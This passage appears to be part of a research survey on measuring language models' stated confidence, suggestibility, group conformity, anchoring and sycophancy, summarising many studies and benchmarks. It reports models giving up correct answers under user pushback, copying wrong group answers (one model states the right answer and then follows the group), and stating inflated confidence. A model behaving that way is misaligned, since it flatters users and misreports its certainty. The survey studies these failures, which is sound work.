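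### Confidence in a supplied answer

Stated confidence is also an unsteady reference point. In another test, Kim and Kang wrote an answer after "Guess:" and let the model fill in only the probability. The trivia set lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the models gave the standard form 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative, although both were correct. The standard form was also much closer to the models' own correct answers.

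Correct answers received only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answers to the same questions. In 46% of pairs, both answers received the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer received more. With the first alternative form of the correct answer on the trivia set, wrong answers received slightly more confidence than correct ones. When a model had answered a question incorrectly, it gave its own answer about as much confidence as the correct one.

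The models gave answers taken from unrelated questions a low average score of 0.183. However, these answers appeared mainly with questions that other models had answered correctly, so the low average may partly reflect easy questions.

### Rewording, grading and unreadable replies

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, varied prompts in the ordinary way and let the answers change too. Their audit covered open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the calibration results come from five of them: Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each model answered 500 questions for every combination of five benchmarks and five prompts. The prompts included a paraphrase, a reordered instruction and a version with three worked examples.

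Dividing the probability of an option letter by the total for all the letters, instead of using the raw probability as the confidence score, changed ECE by 0.149 on average. For Mistral-7B on one prompt for judging the sentiment of film reviews, ECE was 0.891 with the raw probability and 0.066 after the division.

Grading caused an even larger error. One prompt for school science questions told the models to reason step by step, but the grading software took the first character of the reply as the answer. A reply that began with "The" or "Let" was usually marked wrong. Average accuracy with this prompt was 14.2%, compared with 79.6% with the other prompts. Regrading the same replies by their final answer raised it to 75.5%. Calibration compares confidence with accuracy, so this kind of grading fault would make even a well-calibrated model look very overconfident.

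Some findings held when the prompt was reworded. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with up to ten options per question, all five models stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. They were still overconfident when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, but the size of the error changed. On the four easier benchmarks, verbalized confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token confidence and sometimes worse. Karmakar and Chatterjee conclude that "single-phrasing results should not be read as model properties".

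Changing a prompt's wording can also leave almost no confidence figures to score. Under the paraphrased prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence figure in only 0.2% of replies on film reviews and 0.6% on news topics, compared with as many as 100% under other prompts. Averaging over prompts would hide this failure, and the few readable replies may not be typical.

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found a similar breakdown when testing seven models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families on 524 trivia questions. When asked for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, the models stated at least 95 in an average of 91.7% of readable replies. A second prompt offered ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". With this prompt, five of the seven models got at most 4.2% of the questions right, compared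 with model scores of 59% to 76% with the numeric prompt. The second prompt told the models to classify their confidence in "the answer above" without explanation, which may have led them to skip the answer. Cacioli attributes the results to the combination of model, prompt and task, and notes that a richer prompt might get a usable confidence signal from the same models.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. They tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, including GPT-4o and open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters. Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of a model's confidence across ten rewordings that produced equivalent answers. Verbalized confidence scored 0.98 or 0.99 on each of four question sets, and a measure based on token probabilities scored 0.94 or 0.95.

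The two results are compatible because all ten rewordings included the instruction to answer concisely, which mattered most in Kim and Kang's experiment. The rewordings also differed only slightly, such as "answer the question" against "provide an answer to the question".

A model can also be robust by giving every answer the same confidence, so Xia and colleagues measured sensitivity too. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared confidence in the most common answer with confidence in the least common one, after subtracting the variation within the most common group. If a model gave 0.9 to every "1980" and 0.6 to every "1990", its sensitivity on that question would be 0.3. For verbalized confidence, the average was between 0.03 and 0.08. A low score isn't always a fault, since two wrong answers may deserve equally low confidence, but sensitivity was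 only 0.089 even when one answer was right and the other wrong.

Standard metrics can miss this weakness. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues gave an estimator perfect knowledge of each question's difficulty but no access to the answer. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83, but its sensitivity was zero. So a model can score well on both metrics by recognising hard questions, even if it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

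### The habit of stating high numbers

Stated confidence is high under so many prompts that this looks like a real tendency of these models. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the term "confidence prior" for the distribution of confidence numbers a model gives before calibration training. They sampled ten responses per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Stated confidence was below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of the responses, and it was high on wrong answers too.

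The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with a reward for accuracy and calibration:

R = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.04 at 20%, so the model should learn to lower its confidence when it is likely to be wrong. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not improve. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

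Wang and colleagues attribute this to how reinforcement learning samples responses. The training signal for a confidence value i is πᵢ(uᵢ − J), where πᵢ is the probability that the model states that value, uᵢ is the expected calibration reward for stating it, and J is the current average reward. If the model states 20% once in a thousand responses, the signal in favour of 20% is multiplied by 0.001, even if 20% would earn a much higher reward.

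Their remedy is to train the model on examples before reinforcement learning. For each question, they sampled 50 responses and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's grade, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. On a question with a 20% success rate, a correct response gets a target of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.1. They trained on equal numbers of examples at each target level. After the same reinforcement learning, ECE on mathematics was 0.086 with this extra training and 0.145 without it. On general reasoning, it was 0.182 with the training and 0.312 without.

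The tendency to state high numbers therefore doesn't come from one prompt alone, but further training can change it. It may also be weaker in larger reasoning models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose confidence followed difficulty fairly closely in Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy test. The response format still affected calibration after reinforcement learning. Without the extra round of training, models that answered "low", "medium" or "high" had a higher ECE on mathematics than models that gave two-decimal probabilities (0.18 against 0.14), but a lower one on general reasoning (0.24 against 0.33).

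### Overconfidence as suggestibility

In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) propose that asking a model to rate a claim could itself raise the model's confidence in it. If the model has little information about the subject, the claim's appearance in the prompt may count as evidence for it. For example, a model with no information about an actor might give 60% confidence to a birth year of 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to 1990. Wang and Stengel-Eskin call this suggestibility and compare it to a model's tendency to change its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?"

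In a test of this idea, Qwen3-8B generated ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and rated each candidate separately. The rating was the probability of "Yes" when the prompt asked whether the candidate was correct. Confidence in mutually exclusive answers should add up to no more than 1. The hypothesis predicts larger totals on questions the model gets wrong, because those are more often questions it has little knowledge about. If the model's confidence reflected that lack of knowledge, the totals on such questions would instead be near zero. The totals were higher on wrongly answered questions, and GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions.

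The correction divides confidence in the main answer c₀ by the total over the alternatives, or distractors:

corrected confidence = f(c₀) / β, where β = max(1, f(c₀) + Σ f(c) × w_unique(c) × w_contra(c))

Here f is the original confidence. The two weights come from a small language model that predicts whether statements agree or conflict. They reduce the contribution of distractors that repeat one another or don't contradict the main answer. For example, GPT-4.1 answered that a Mufti of Tunisia had served for 17 years, with a confidence of 0.85. It also gave 0.90 to 11 years, 0.78 to eight years and 0.90 to the correct answer, three years. The weighted total was 6.19, so the corrected confidence was 0.85 / 6.19, or about 0.14.

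On SimpleQA this correction cut ECE from 0.547 to 0.164 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.409 to 0.105 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dividing by a number above 1 would lower ECE for almost any overconfident model, so the AUROC figures are more informative. AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.729 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.617 to 0.662 for Gemini, which means the totals also helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The full method averages the corrected figure with agreement among repeated samples. This lowered ECE further for both models, to just under 0.09, but raised it from 0.084 to 0.177 for the small Qwen3-1.7B on trivia.

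The evidence that the correction works is stronger than the evidence for its explanation. The model had read the claim before giving every rating in the test, so there was no comparison condition without a suggestion. A model that says "yes" or states a high number whenever it is unsure would produce the same large totals. The models in the study of confidence priors were overconfident about answers they had just worked out themselves, with no candidate answer in the prompt, which suggests that suggestibility is at most part of the cause.

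### What a fixed procedure makes possible

Measured confidence depends on the procedure, but models can still be compared fairly if they are all tested the same way. Blood pressure depends on posture, so doctors have every patient sit down. If testers use the same prompt, grading rule and formula for every model, and report all three, anyone can repeat the comparison. Results under a fixed procedure can also be very steady. Cacioli split the trivia questions in half at random, and for all 14 combinations of model and prompt, both halves led to the same verdict on whether the model's confidence was usable.

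A simple breakdown shows how far such a comparison reaches. Write the score of model m under procedure p as

S(m, p) = μ + M(m) + P(p) + I(m, p)

where μ is the overall average, M is the model's general level, P is the effect that the procedure has on all models, and I is the effect it has on this model in particular. The difference between models a and b under one procedure is then

S(a, p) − S(b, p) = [M(a) − M(b)] + [I(a, p) − I(b, p)]

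Using the same procedure for every model is fairer than mixing procedures because the shared effect P cancels out. The effects specific to each model remain, and a test with only one procedure can't separate them from each model's general level. Suppose model A has an ECE of 0.05 with percentages and 0.20 with verbal labels, while model B has 0.10 with both. A test with percentages would correctly show that A is better calibrated in that format, but B would be the better choice for an application that uses labels.

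Individual effects can be large. In Kim and Kang's multiple-choice test, changing the text before the answer moved the ECE gap by at most 0.057 for four of the models, but by 0.148 and 0.343 for Qwen3.5-9B on the two question sets. To support a claim about a model's general calibration, researchers therefore need to choose several procedures in advance and show that the ranking holds across them. Claims that a model is overconfident or underconfident may pass this test more easily than claims about how large the error is, as the claim of overconfidence on MMLU-Pro did.

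Confidence for a single application should be measured with the procedure that application will use. Kim and Kang fitted a correction that converted token confidence into the chance of being right under one prompt, then applied it to the same answers under another. In all 20 settings, the Brier score was worse than with a correction fitted under the second prompt, by an average of 0.124 in one direction and 0.149 when the prompts were swapped. A company that wants its chatbot to decline questions below a certain confidence should therefore set that threshold using the chatbot's own prompt.

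## Suggestibility and tests of group pressure

The word "suggestibility", which Wang and Stengel-Eskin applied to overconfident models, has a longer history in psychology. Since about 1900, psychologists have studied whether leading questions change what witnesses report, which courts need to know. In a separate line of research, psychologists have measured how often people agree with a group that is plainly wrong. Researchers have adapted these group experiments for language models, with results that can look contradictory. In one study, models almost never followed a wrong group unless the prompt named the experiment. In another, a group's choice moved newer models by almost 50 percentage points.

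### The Gudjonsson scale

Gísli Guðjónsson, a psychologist who had been a detective in Iceland, created the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale in 1983. It measures how readily a person accepts leading questions and changes their answers under criticism. The procedure in *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly* has five steps:

1. The interviewer reads out a story of 180 words with 40 significant details.
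2. The person recalls as much of it as possible, immediately and again after 50 minutes.
3. The interviewer asks 20 questions about the story, 15 of them misleading.
4. The interviewer criticises the person's performance.
5. The interviewer asks all 20 questions again.

Some misleading questions ask about details that aren't in the story, and others offer two alternatives that are both false. *Evaluating autobiographical skills and their relationship with suggestibility in children* gives the example "Did John grab the boy's arm or shoulder?" In that paper's version of the test, the interviewer tells the child that some answers were wrong and asks the child to be more accurate.

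Yield is the number of misleading questions, from 0 to 15, that the person goes along with in the first round. Shift is the number of answers that change after the criticism. Total suggestibility is the sum of the two, so someone who accepts four misleading suggestions and later changes six answers scores 10.

Yield and shift seem to reflect different tendencies. Hein, Scheuble and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*, found separate factors for them in the answers of 560 students. Szpitalak and Polczyk (2020), in *Reducing interrogative suggestibility*, lowered both scores by praising people's memory, but praise for independent judgement lowered only shift. *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility*, a study of 454 children, found that scores on a questionnaire about going along with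 other people's demands correlated strongly with yield and only modestly with shift. This is evidence against treating yield as a measure of poor memory and shift as a measure of weakness under pressure.

A high score also doesn't show that the person's memory has changed. Someone may answer "shoulder" just to satisfy the interviewer, and *Interrogative Suggestibility* (Mastroberardino and Marucci, 2013) treats it as unresolved whether such answers come from compliance or false memory. *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* explains that one way to investigate this is to ask for the story again a week later. If false details from the questions appear in the person's own account, the suggestion has probably entered their memory.

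### Altered memories and wrong majorities

Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer had found such a delayed effect in 1974. They showed students a film of a car crash, then asked some how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other and others how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. A week later, 32% of the "smashed into" group said they had seen broken glass, compared with 14% of the "hit" group, though the film showed none. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect, in which misleading information after an event changes what people report about it.

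In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, a volunteer and several other people looked at a line and said aloud which of three other lines, also in view, had the same length. The other people were working for Asch, and on most rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the volunteer's turn. Volunteers gave that answer in about a third of these rounds. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) puts the rate at 32%, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) at 37%.

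*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that in Asch's conformity experiments, a majority of three was enough to produce the full effect. A single ally who gave the correct answer cut the rate of conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. *Asch Meets HRI* (2023) cautions that Asch's sample was small and consisted entirely of young white men, and that some later replications failed.

Asch's volunteers could have had two reasons to agree with the group. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished informational influence, in which people treat others' answers as evidence about what is true, from normative influence, in which people agree to gain acceptance or avoid rejection. Having volunteers answer in secret helps to separate the two, because they have less reason to fear the group's disapproval, while the group's answers are as informative as before.

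### Tendencies that look alike

A changed answer can have many causes, and a test needs the right comparison to tell them apart.

| Tendency | What moves the answer | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestibility | Someone or something proposes an answer or claim | The same answer mentioned without endorsement |
| Compliance | A demand, whatever the person believes | The same question once the demand no longer applies |
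| Conformity | Answers that other participants reportedly gave | The same question without the participants |
| Anchoring | A number in the question, even if nobody proposes it as the answer | The same question with a higher or lower number |
| Sensitivity to wording | Phrasing or answer options that favour no particular answer | Several neutral rewordings |

These categories overlap. Conformity, for example, is suggestibility when the suggestion comes from a group. Many psychologists also doubt that suggestibility is a single trait, even in people.

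A model may choose B more often simply because the letter has just appeared in the prompt. To control for this, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) includes sentences that merely state that B is one of the options. Other versions of the prompt say that a stranger, or a professor in the field, gave B as the answer. The difference between the stranger and the bare mention measures the effect of an endorsement, and the difference between the professor and the stranger measures the effect of expertise.

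Wording alone can have a large effect on models' answers. *MuSeToM* (2026), a test of how models predict changes of belief from sensory cues in stories, gave 90 items to DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama-4-Maverick, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. With the original wording, adding an option for uncertainty lowered the rate of predicted change from 76.7% to 59.2% on items with cues meant to cause a change. This isn't suggestibility, because nobody had suggested a different answer.

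### What does not carry over to a model

Definitions of suggestibility in people usually involve memory. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) defines it in humans as a distortion that brings false information into a recollection. For models, the paper defines it as putting false information in a reply because the user's prompt was inaccurate. The definition for models does not require an earlier event or an altered record of one.

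This makes the Gudjonsson procedure hard to copy. If the story stays in the prompt, the model can consult the exact text while it answers. If the tester removes it, the model has no memory of the story, not even a fading one. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, met this problem when designing a test of whether earlier exposure to a statement made GPT-3 judge it truer. They rejected using two separate prompts because nothing could carry over from one to the other. Some chatbots now save notes between conversations, and a false suggestion in those notes could resurface a week later. That would look more like the delayed effect in people, although the notes would only be stored text.

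Language models show a rough analogue of the misinformation effect. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) put false statements, such as "Water itself is highly toxic", into the prompts of ChatGPT, Vicuna and Alpaca. Accuracy fell on questions about the statement, and fell less on more distantly related ones. The drop was larger when the source seemed more credible. Unlike Loftus's students, who had to rely on memory, the models had the false statement in front of them while answering.

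Fear of disapproval doesn't obviously carry over to language models either. A volunteer who contradicted Asch's group risked embarrassment, but the "participants" in a prompt are lines of text that can't reject anyone. A model may still imitate people who give in to a group, since its training text describes many of them. Post-training may also add a tendency to please the user, which the next section discusses. Soffer and colleagues point out that this tendency doesn't readily explain agreement with other participants, since training doesn't reward the model for their approval.

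Even the shift score would need a new control, because a model that samples its words at random may change some answers when a tester repeats the questions without criticism. If three of 20 answers change without criticism and eight change with it, only about five of the changes are due to the criticism.

No validated version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale for language models appears to exist. The closest work is *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which uses three facets (yielding, obedience and social acceptance) of a scale abbreviated GCS, apparently the related Gudjonsson Compliance Scale. For their main test, the researchers replaced the original questionnaire with scenarios that offer a choice between two reasonable courses of action. They tested open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on 20 behavioural patterns, including these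 three facets. Two halves of the scenarios gave very similar profiles over all 20 patterns (an average correlation of 0.933). This is evidence that the profiles as a whole are reliable, but not that the three facets measure a model's suggestibility.

### Early benchmarks of conformity

Asch's experiment is easier to adapt because the answers of the other participants can simply go into the prompt. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice questions that call for reasoning or interpretation. Six other agents answered before the model under test. For groups meant to mislead the model, the conformity rate was

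questions right alone but wrong with the group / questions right alone

The main results cover one model from each of five families, all now old: Gemma2-27B, Llama3-70B, Qwen2-72B, GPT-4o and Llama3.1-405B. The average rate was 23.5% when the group gave a wrong answer in a single round, and 31.3% when the group answered earlier questions correctly before giving a wrong answer.

The highest average "conformity" rate, 47.2%, is misleadingly named because it measures distrust of a group with a bad record. In that condition, the group had been wrong in earlier rounds but gave the correct answer in the last one. A model counted as conforming if it then answered wrongly, which usually meant rejecting the group's answer. This affects comparisons between models. Qwen2-7B had a rate of 95.3% with a group that was simply wrong and 27.5% in the distrust condition, while Llama3.1-8B had 35.3% and 91.2%.

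Soffer and colleagues used a stricter measure. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly alone, and counted conformity only if the model then chose the same wrong answer that seven participants had given. Across 12 open Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the average conformity rate on nine tasks was 13.3%. It fell to 6.7% when the prompt asked the models to explain their reasoning first.

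One task was Asch's own, with lines drawn as rows of equals signs. Five of the 12 models exceeded the human conformity rate of 32% on this task. All five had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and models of that size often chose the wrong line even without a group, so some of their conformity may come from uncertainty about the lengths. Asch chose lines because people can easily see which ones match, but matching them is harder for a small model that reads them as characters.

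### Frontier models and ambiguous words

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, wanted a task that comes as naturally to a language model as comparing lines does to a person, so they chose filling in a missing word. In October 2026 they tested GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon on ten sentences, such as one about a plain-looking soup that was surprisingly ____.

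Each model first filled in each blank 100 times in separate conversations. Words that appeared at least five times counted as its preferred words. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then suggested words for the same blank that were close in meaning to the tested model's most frequent word, somewhat similar to it or very different from it. The alternatives were the suggested words that the tested model had never written.

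The main test was a multiple-choice question with two of these words and two fillers. Each model answered it 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all chosen the same word. This was always the word of the pair that the model had picked less often alone. The conformity shift is the change in how often the model chose it:

Δₙ = kₙ / Nₙ − k₀ / N₀

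Here n is the number of participants, k is the number of times the model chose their word, and N is the number of valid answers. If a model chose the word 10 times in 100 when alone and 60 times in 100 with the group, the shift would be 50 percentage points.

With ten participants, the average shift was 49 points when the group favoured another of the model's preferred words. When the choice was between the model's most frequent word and a word it had never written, the shift was 30 points for close alternatives, 24 for somewhat similar ones and 0 for distant ones. GPT-6 Sol never chose "spectacular" over "breathtaking" for a mountain view when it answered alone, but did so 99% of the time after two participants had. It never switched from "delicious" to "disgusting" for the soup, however many participants chose "disgusting".

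For two preferred words, the shift with ten participants ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Going from five participants to ten changed the averages by less than 3 points.

The method exaggerates some shifts slightly. Suppose a model is equally likely to choose either of two words. In 100 trials, chance alone would leave the less frequent word with about 46 choices on average, and a second run would average about 50. This shift of 4 points would occur without any group pressure, but it is far too small to explain an average shift of 49 points.

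Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model far from its own answer through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this. The zeros for distant words also leave open whether the sentence itself would stop the model at some point, since a soup can't be both pleasantly surprising and disgusting.

### Naming the experiment

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) used the line task again but varied what the prompt disclosed about it. The prompt presented the task as a routine group task in the unlabelled version and as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment in the named version. Five scripted participants gave a wrong answer before the model replied. Bose also made a version that replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols, to reduce overlap with descriptions of Asch's work in the training data.

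Without the experiment's name, conformity on the line task was 0% in all three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Each figure comes from 120 trials, so the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Naming the experiment left both Llama models below 1% but raised gpt-oss-120B to 83.3%. On the invented symbols, it raised gpt-oss-120B from 0% to 39.2%.

Bose discusses several explanations for this jump besides a general weakness for social pressure:

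- Recognition: the model identifies a famous experiment and acts as it expects a participant to act.
- Recall: the model reproduces published results that it met in training.
- Instruction: the label tells the model what to do, since it contains the word "conformity".

Some of gpt-oss-120B's replies are evidence against simple confusion about the lines, because the model stated the correct answer and then wrote that it was following the group. Recall of Asch's statistics also fits the results poorly. It would predict a conformity rate near one third, and the effect also appeared, though more weakly, with symbols that Asch never used.

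Recall may matter more for Llama 3.3 70B. When Bose named the experiment and also described the model as someone who "values group harmony highly", its conformity was 46.2% with lines but only 3.8% with symbols. For gpt-oss-120B, the same combination gave 96.7% and 85.8%. The description is close to an instruction to agree, so these figures don't show how an agreeable personality affects conformity.

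Giving the task a wrong label would help separate the remaining explanations. If a prompt called the line task an anchoring study and the model stopped conforming, the model would be responding to the label rather than the task's structure. Bose proposes this test but has not run it. A label such as "a replication of Asch's 1951 study", without the word "conformity", would show whether that word was enough to cause the effect.

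Bose's 0% and the 49 points in the word test can both be right because the tasks differ. The line task has one correct answer that a capable model can work out, so a unanimous wrong group gives it little reason to change. In the word test, two words can both be good answers for a blank, and other people's choices are a reasonable way to decide between them. The word test was most like the line task when the suggested word was distant, because distant words were usually wrong in context and often the opposite of the model's own choice. The frontier models didn't adopt those words either.

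Recognizing Asch's experiment is also unlikely to explain the word results. The prompts never named the experiment, and a model imitating an Asch volunteer should sometimes have chosen the plainly wrong word.

The high rates in Soffer and colleagues' small models fit the same account. In that study, each line was a row of characters. One reply that Bose quotes gives the correct line a length of 15 units, which suggests that the lengths in Bose's study were available as numbers. Numbers would make the task far easier for a small model. But the studies used different models, and Bose's label might have a weaker or stronger effect on the frontier models of late 2026.

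### Public votes and secret votes

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou compare a group's influence between two preferred words to informational influence, and its influence towards words that the model never wrote to normative influence. They say they don't mean that a model feels social pressure. The comparison is loose, because a close synonym can be a good answer even if the model never wrote it, and the group's choice of it is still evidence.

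Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues tested the distinction more directly in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (April 2026). They prompted the model to imagine a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. They gave it a private preference for one fruit and told it that several others preferred the other. There was no correct answer. They then added one sentence stating either that everyone would see the model's vote or that the ballot was secret. The others' preferences were equally informative in both cases, so any difference in conformity should come from whether the vote was public.

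When the group included four other people, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama-3.1-70B conformed more in the public vote. GPT-5.1 did so only when the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review or that the group would keep working together. A statement that the others had inspected the room's walls and lighting, used to test informational influence, increased conformity in all five of these models. Llama-3.1-8B hardly responded to this statement or to anything else.

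This is evidence that cues about reputation affect these models, but the effect may come from how the prompt reads. A sentence about visible votes or a performance review may make going along with the group the expected next step in the story, much as the word "conformity" may have done in Bose's prompt. Statistical certainty is also hard to judge, because repeats of one prompt produce nearly identical responses when the temperature is at or near zero. Bito and colleagues repeated each condition 120 times at such temperatures for every model except GPT-5.1, whose temperature they could not set.

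Soffer and colleagues told models that they belonged to Group Blue and labelled the other participants Blue or Green. Conformity was 16.4% when Blue participants unanimously gave a wrong answer and 4.2% when Green participants did. The colours carried no information about who was likely to be right, so evidence alone can't justify the difference. Unlike Asch's volunteers, the models conformed about as much when one participant gave the correct answer. In tests without group labels, average conformity was 14.1% with such an ally and 13.3% without one.

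### Anchoring and the only number available

Bose also tested gpt-oss-120B for anchoring, the pull of a number on a later estimate. In a well-known demonstration from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimates were 25% and 45%. A common anchoring index divides the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors:

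index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Here it is 20 / 55, or about 0.36. A value of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means estimates moved as far as the anchors did. Bose uses about 0.49 as the typical human value.

On general knowledge questions, the model's median anchoring index was exactly 0. On questions about invented commodities, where it had nothing to recall, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model essentially repeated the number in the prompt. Unlike conformity, anchoring hardly depended on whether the prompt named the effect.

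Repeating the number isn't necessarily a bias. Suppose a careful estimator has its own estimate m and reads an anchor a. If it treats the two as independent measurements, the best combination is

estimate = w · a + (1 − w) · m, where w = σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_a²)

The variance σ_m² measures how uncertain the estimator is about m, and σ_a² measures how unreliable it considers the anchor. If the weight w is the same for a high and a low anchor, m cancels out of the index, which then equals w. The index is near 0 for someone who knows the answer, because σ_m² is near zero, and near 1 for someone with no knowledge, because σ_m² is very large. Both of Bose's results match this rule, and the human value of 0.49 would mean giving the anchor about as much weight as one's own estimate.

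The rule also shows when anchoring is an error. The number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel had no connection with Africa, so σ_a² was effectively infinite and the weight should have been zero. But a number that appears in a question without explanation might well be informative. To test gpt-oss-120B for bias, a tester could say that the number came from a die roll or, as Bose suggests, use quantities the model knows only partly.

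Two other tests on gpt-oss-120B gave different patterns. In a framing test, which describes the same outcomes as gains or as losses, the model almost always chose the safe option when the prompt didn't name the effect. When the prompt named it, the model chose the safe option 99.4% of the time if the outcomes were described as gains and 37.5% of the time if they were described as losses. The model showed no sunk cost effect (the tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already spent on it), whether or not the prompt named the effect. Bose therefore reports a separate profile for each effect and rejects a single score for susceptibility to bias, because an average wouldn't accurately describe any of these results.

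## What sycophancy tests count as sycophancy

Sycophancy tests replace Asch's group with a single user, who may state an opinion, dispute a correct answer, ask for a proof of a false theorem, describe a family quarrel or submit a piece of work. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether a reply favours the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. Open agreement with a user's checkable error appeared in 44 of the papers, and open praise of the user's abilities or character in 12. Only one covered subtler flattery of those traits, such as lowering the standard for the user's work. Most published evidence on sycophancy therefore concerns models agreeing with factual errors.

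### Tests of agreement and concession

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues used a language model to write many test questions. Some began with a user's biography, such as "I am a 38 year old PhD candidate in computer science at MIT". The researchers counted how often the model gave the answer this user would prefer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that larger models did so more often. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested free-form replies from five AI assistants. In one of their questions, the user asks what lies beneath Denver airport and hesitantly guesses a secret military base.

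A model's answer can match the user's view for reasons other than sycophancy. The user's biography can be relevant, since the answer to a tax question depends on the country, and the model may already have held the same opinion. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scores its opinion test only by how often the model mirrors the user's view. Suppose a model supports a policy 60% of the time when the user is neutral, 70% when the user supports it and 50% when the user opposes it. With equal numbers of supporters and opponents, it mirrors the user 60% of the time. But its neutral answers would have matched 50% of those users, so the user's opinion accounts for only 10 percentage points.

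*Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) proposes a cleaner test based on a bet. In one version, the user and a friend bet on rival answers to a factual question. In the other, two friends do. A model that favours whichever answer comes first will do so in both versions, so a tester can look for extra support for an answer when the user backs it.

Other tests let the model answer first and then challenge it. Sharma and colleagues did this by asking "Are you sure?", as did Philippe Laban and colleagues in their 2023 FlipFlop experiment. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a finding that models changed 46% of their classifications after this question alone, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. The user has proposed no answer for the model to agree with. In conversation, the question is often a hint that the answer was wrong, and the model may be treating it that way. As with the Gudjonsson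 shift score, some answers would also change by chance. If a model gives probability p to one of two labels and draws its answer again, the two draws differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% at p = 0.9 and 50% at p = 0.5.

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) had the user contradict the model with rebuttals of four strengths. (*Are You Sure You're Sure?* audits the wording of these rebuttals; see a later section.) It called a change from a right answer to a wrong one regressive sycophancy, and a change from a wrong answer to a right one progressive sycophancy. In ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, it found progressive changes in 43.52% of cases and regressive changes in 14.66%. About three quarters of the changes counted as sycophancy therefore corrected a mistake. Ye and colleagues' review describes progressive sycophancy as agreement with incorrect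 rebuttals, which is the opposite of *SycEval*'s definition.

The split between regressive and progressive changes also depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Suppose two models concede in 20% of exchanges, whether or not their first answer was right. A model that starts with 80% correct answers will show regressive changes in 16% of cases and progressive changes in 4%. A model that starts with 30% correct will show 6% and 14%. The more accurate model looks more harmfully sycophantic, even though both concede equally often.

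*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduces SYCON Bench, which applies pressure over several turns of free conversation. It records the turn at which the model first stops challenging the user's false assumption and how many times the model reverses its position. Neither figure is enough alone. A model that accepts the false assumption at once and never wavers has no reversals, so it looks perfectly stable by that count. A late concession may also have a different cause from an early one, because by then the conversation contains more of the user's claims and arguments.

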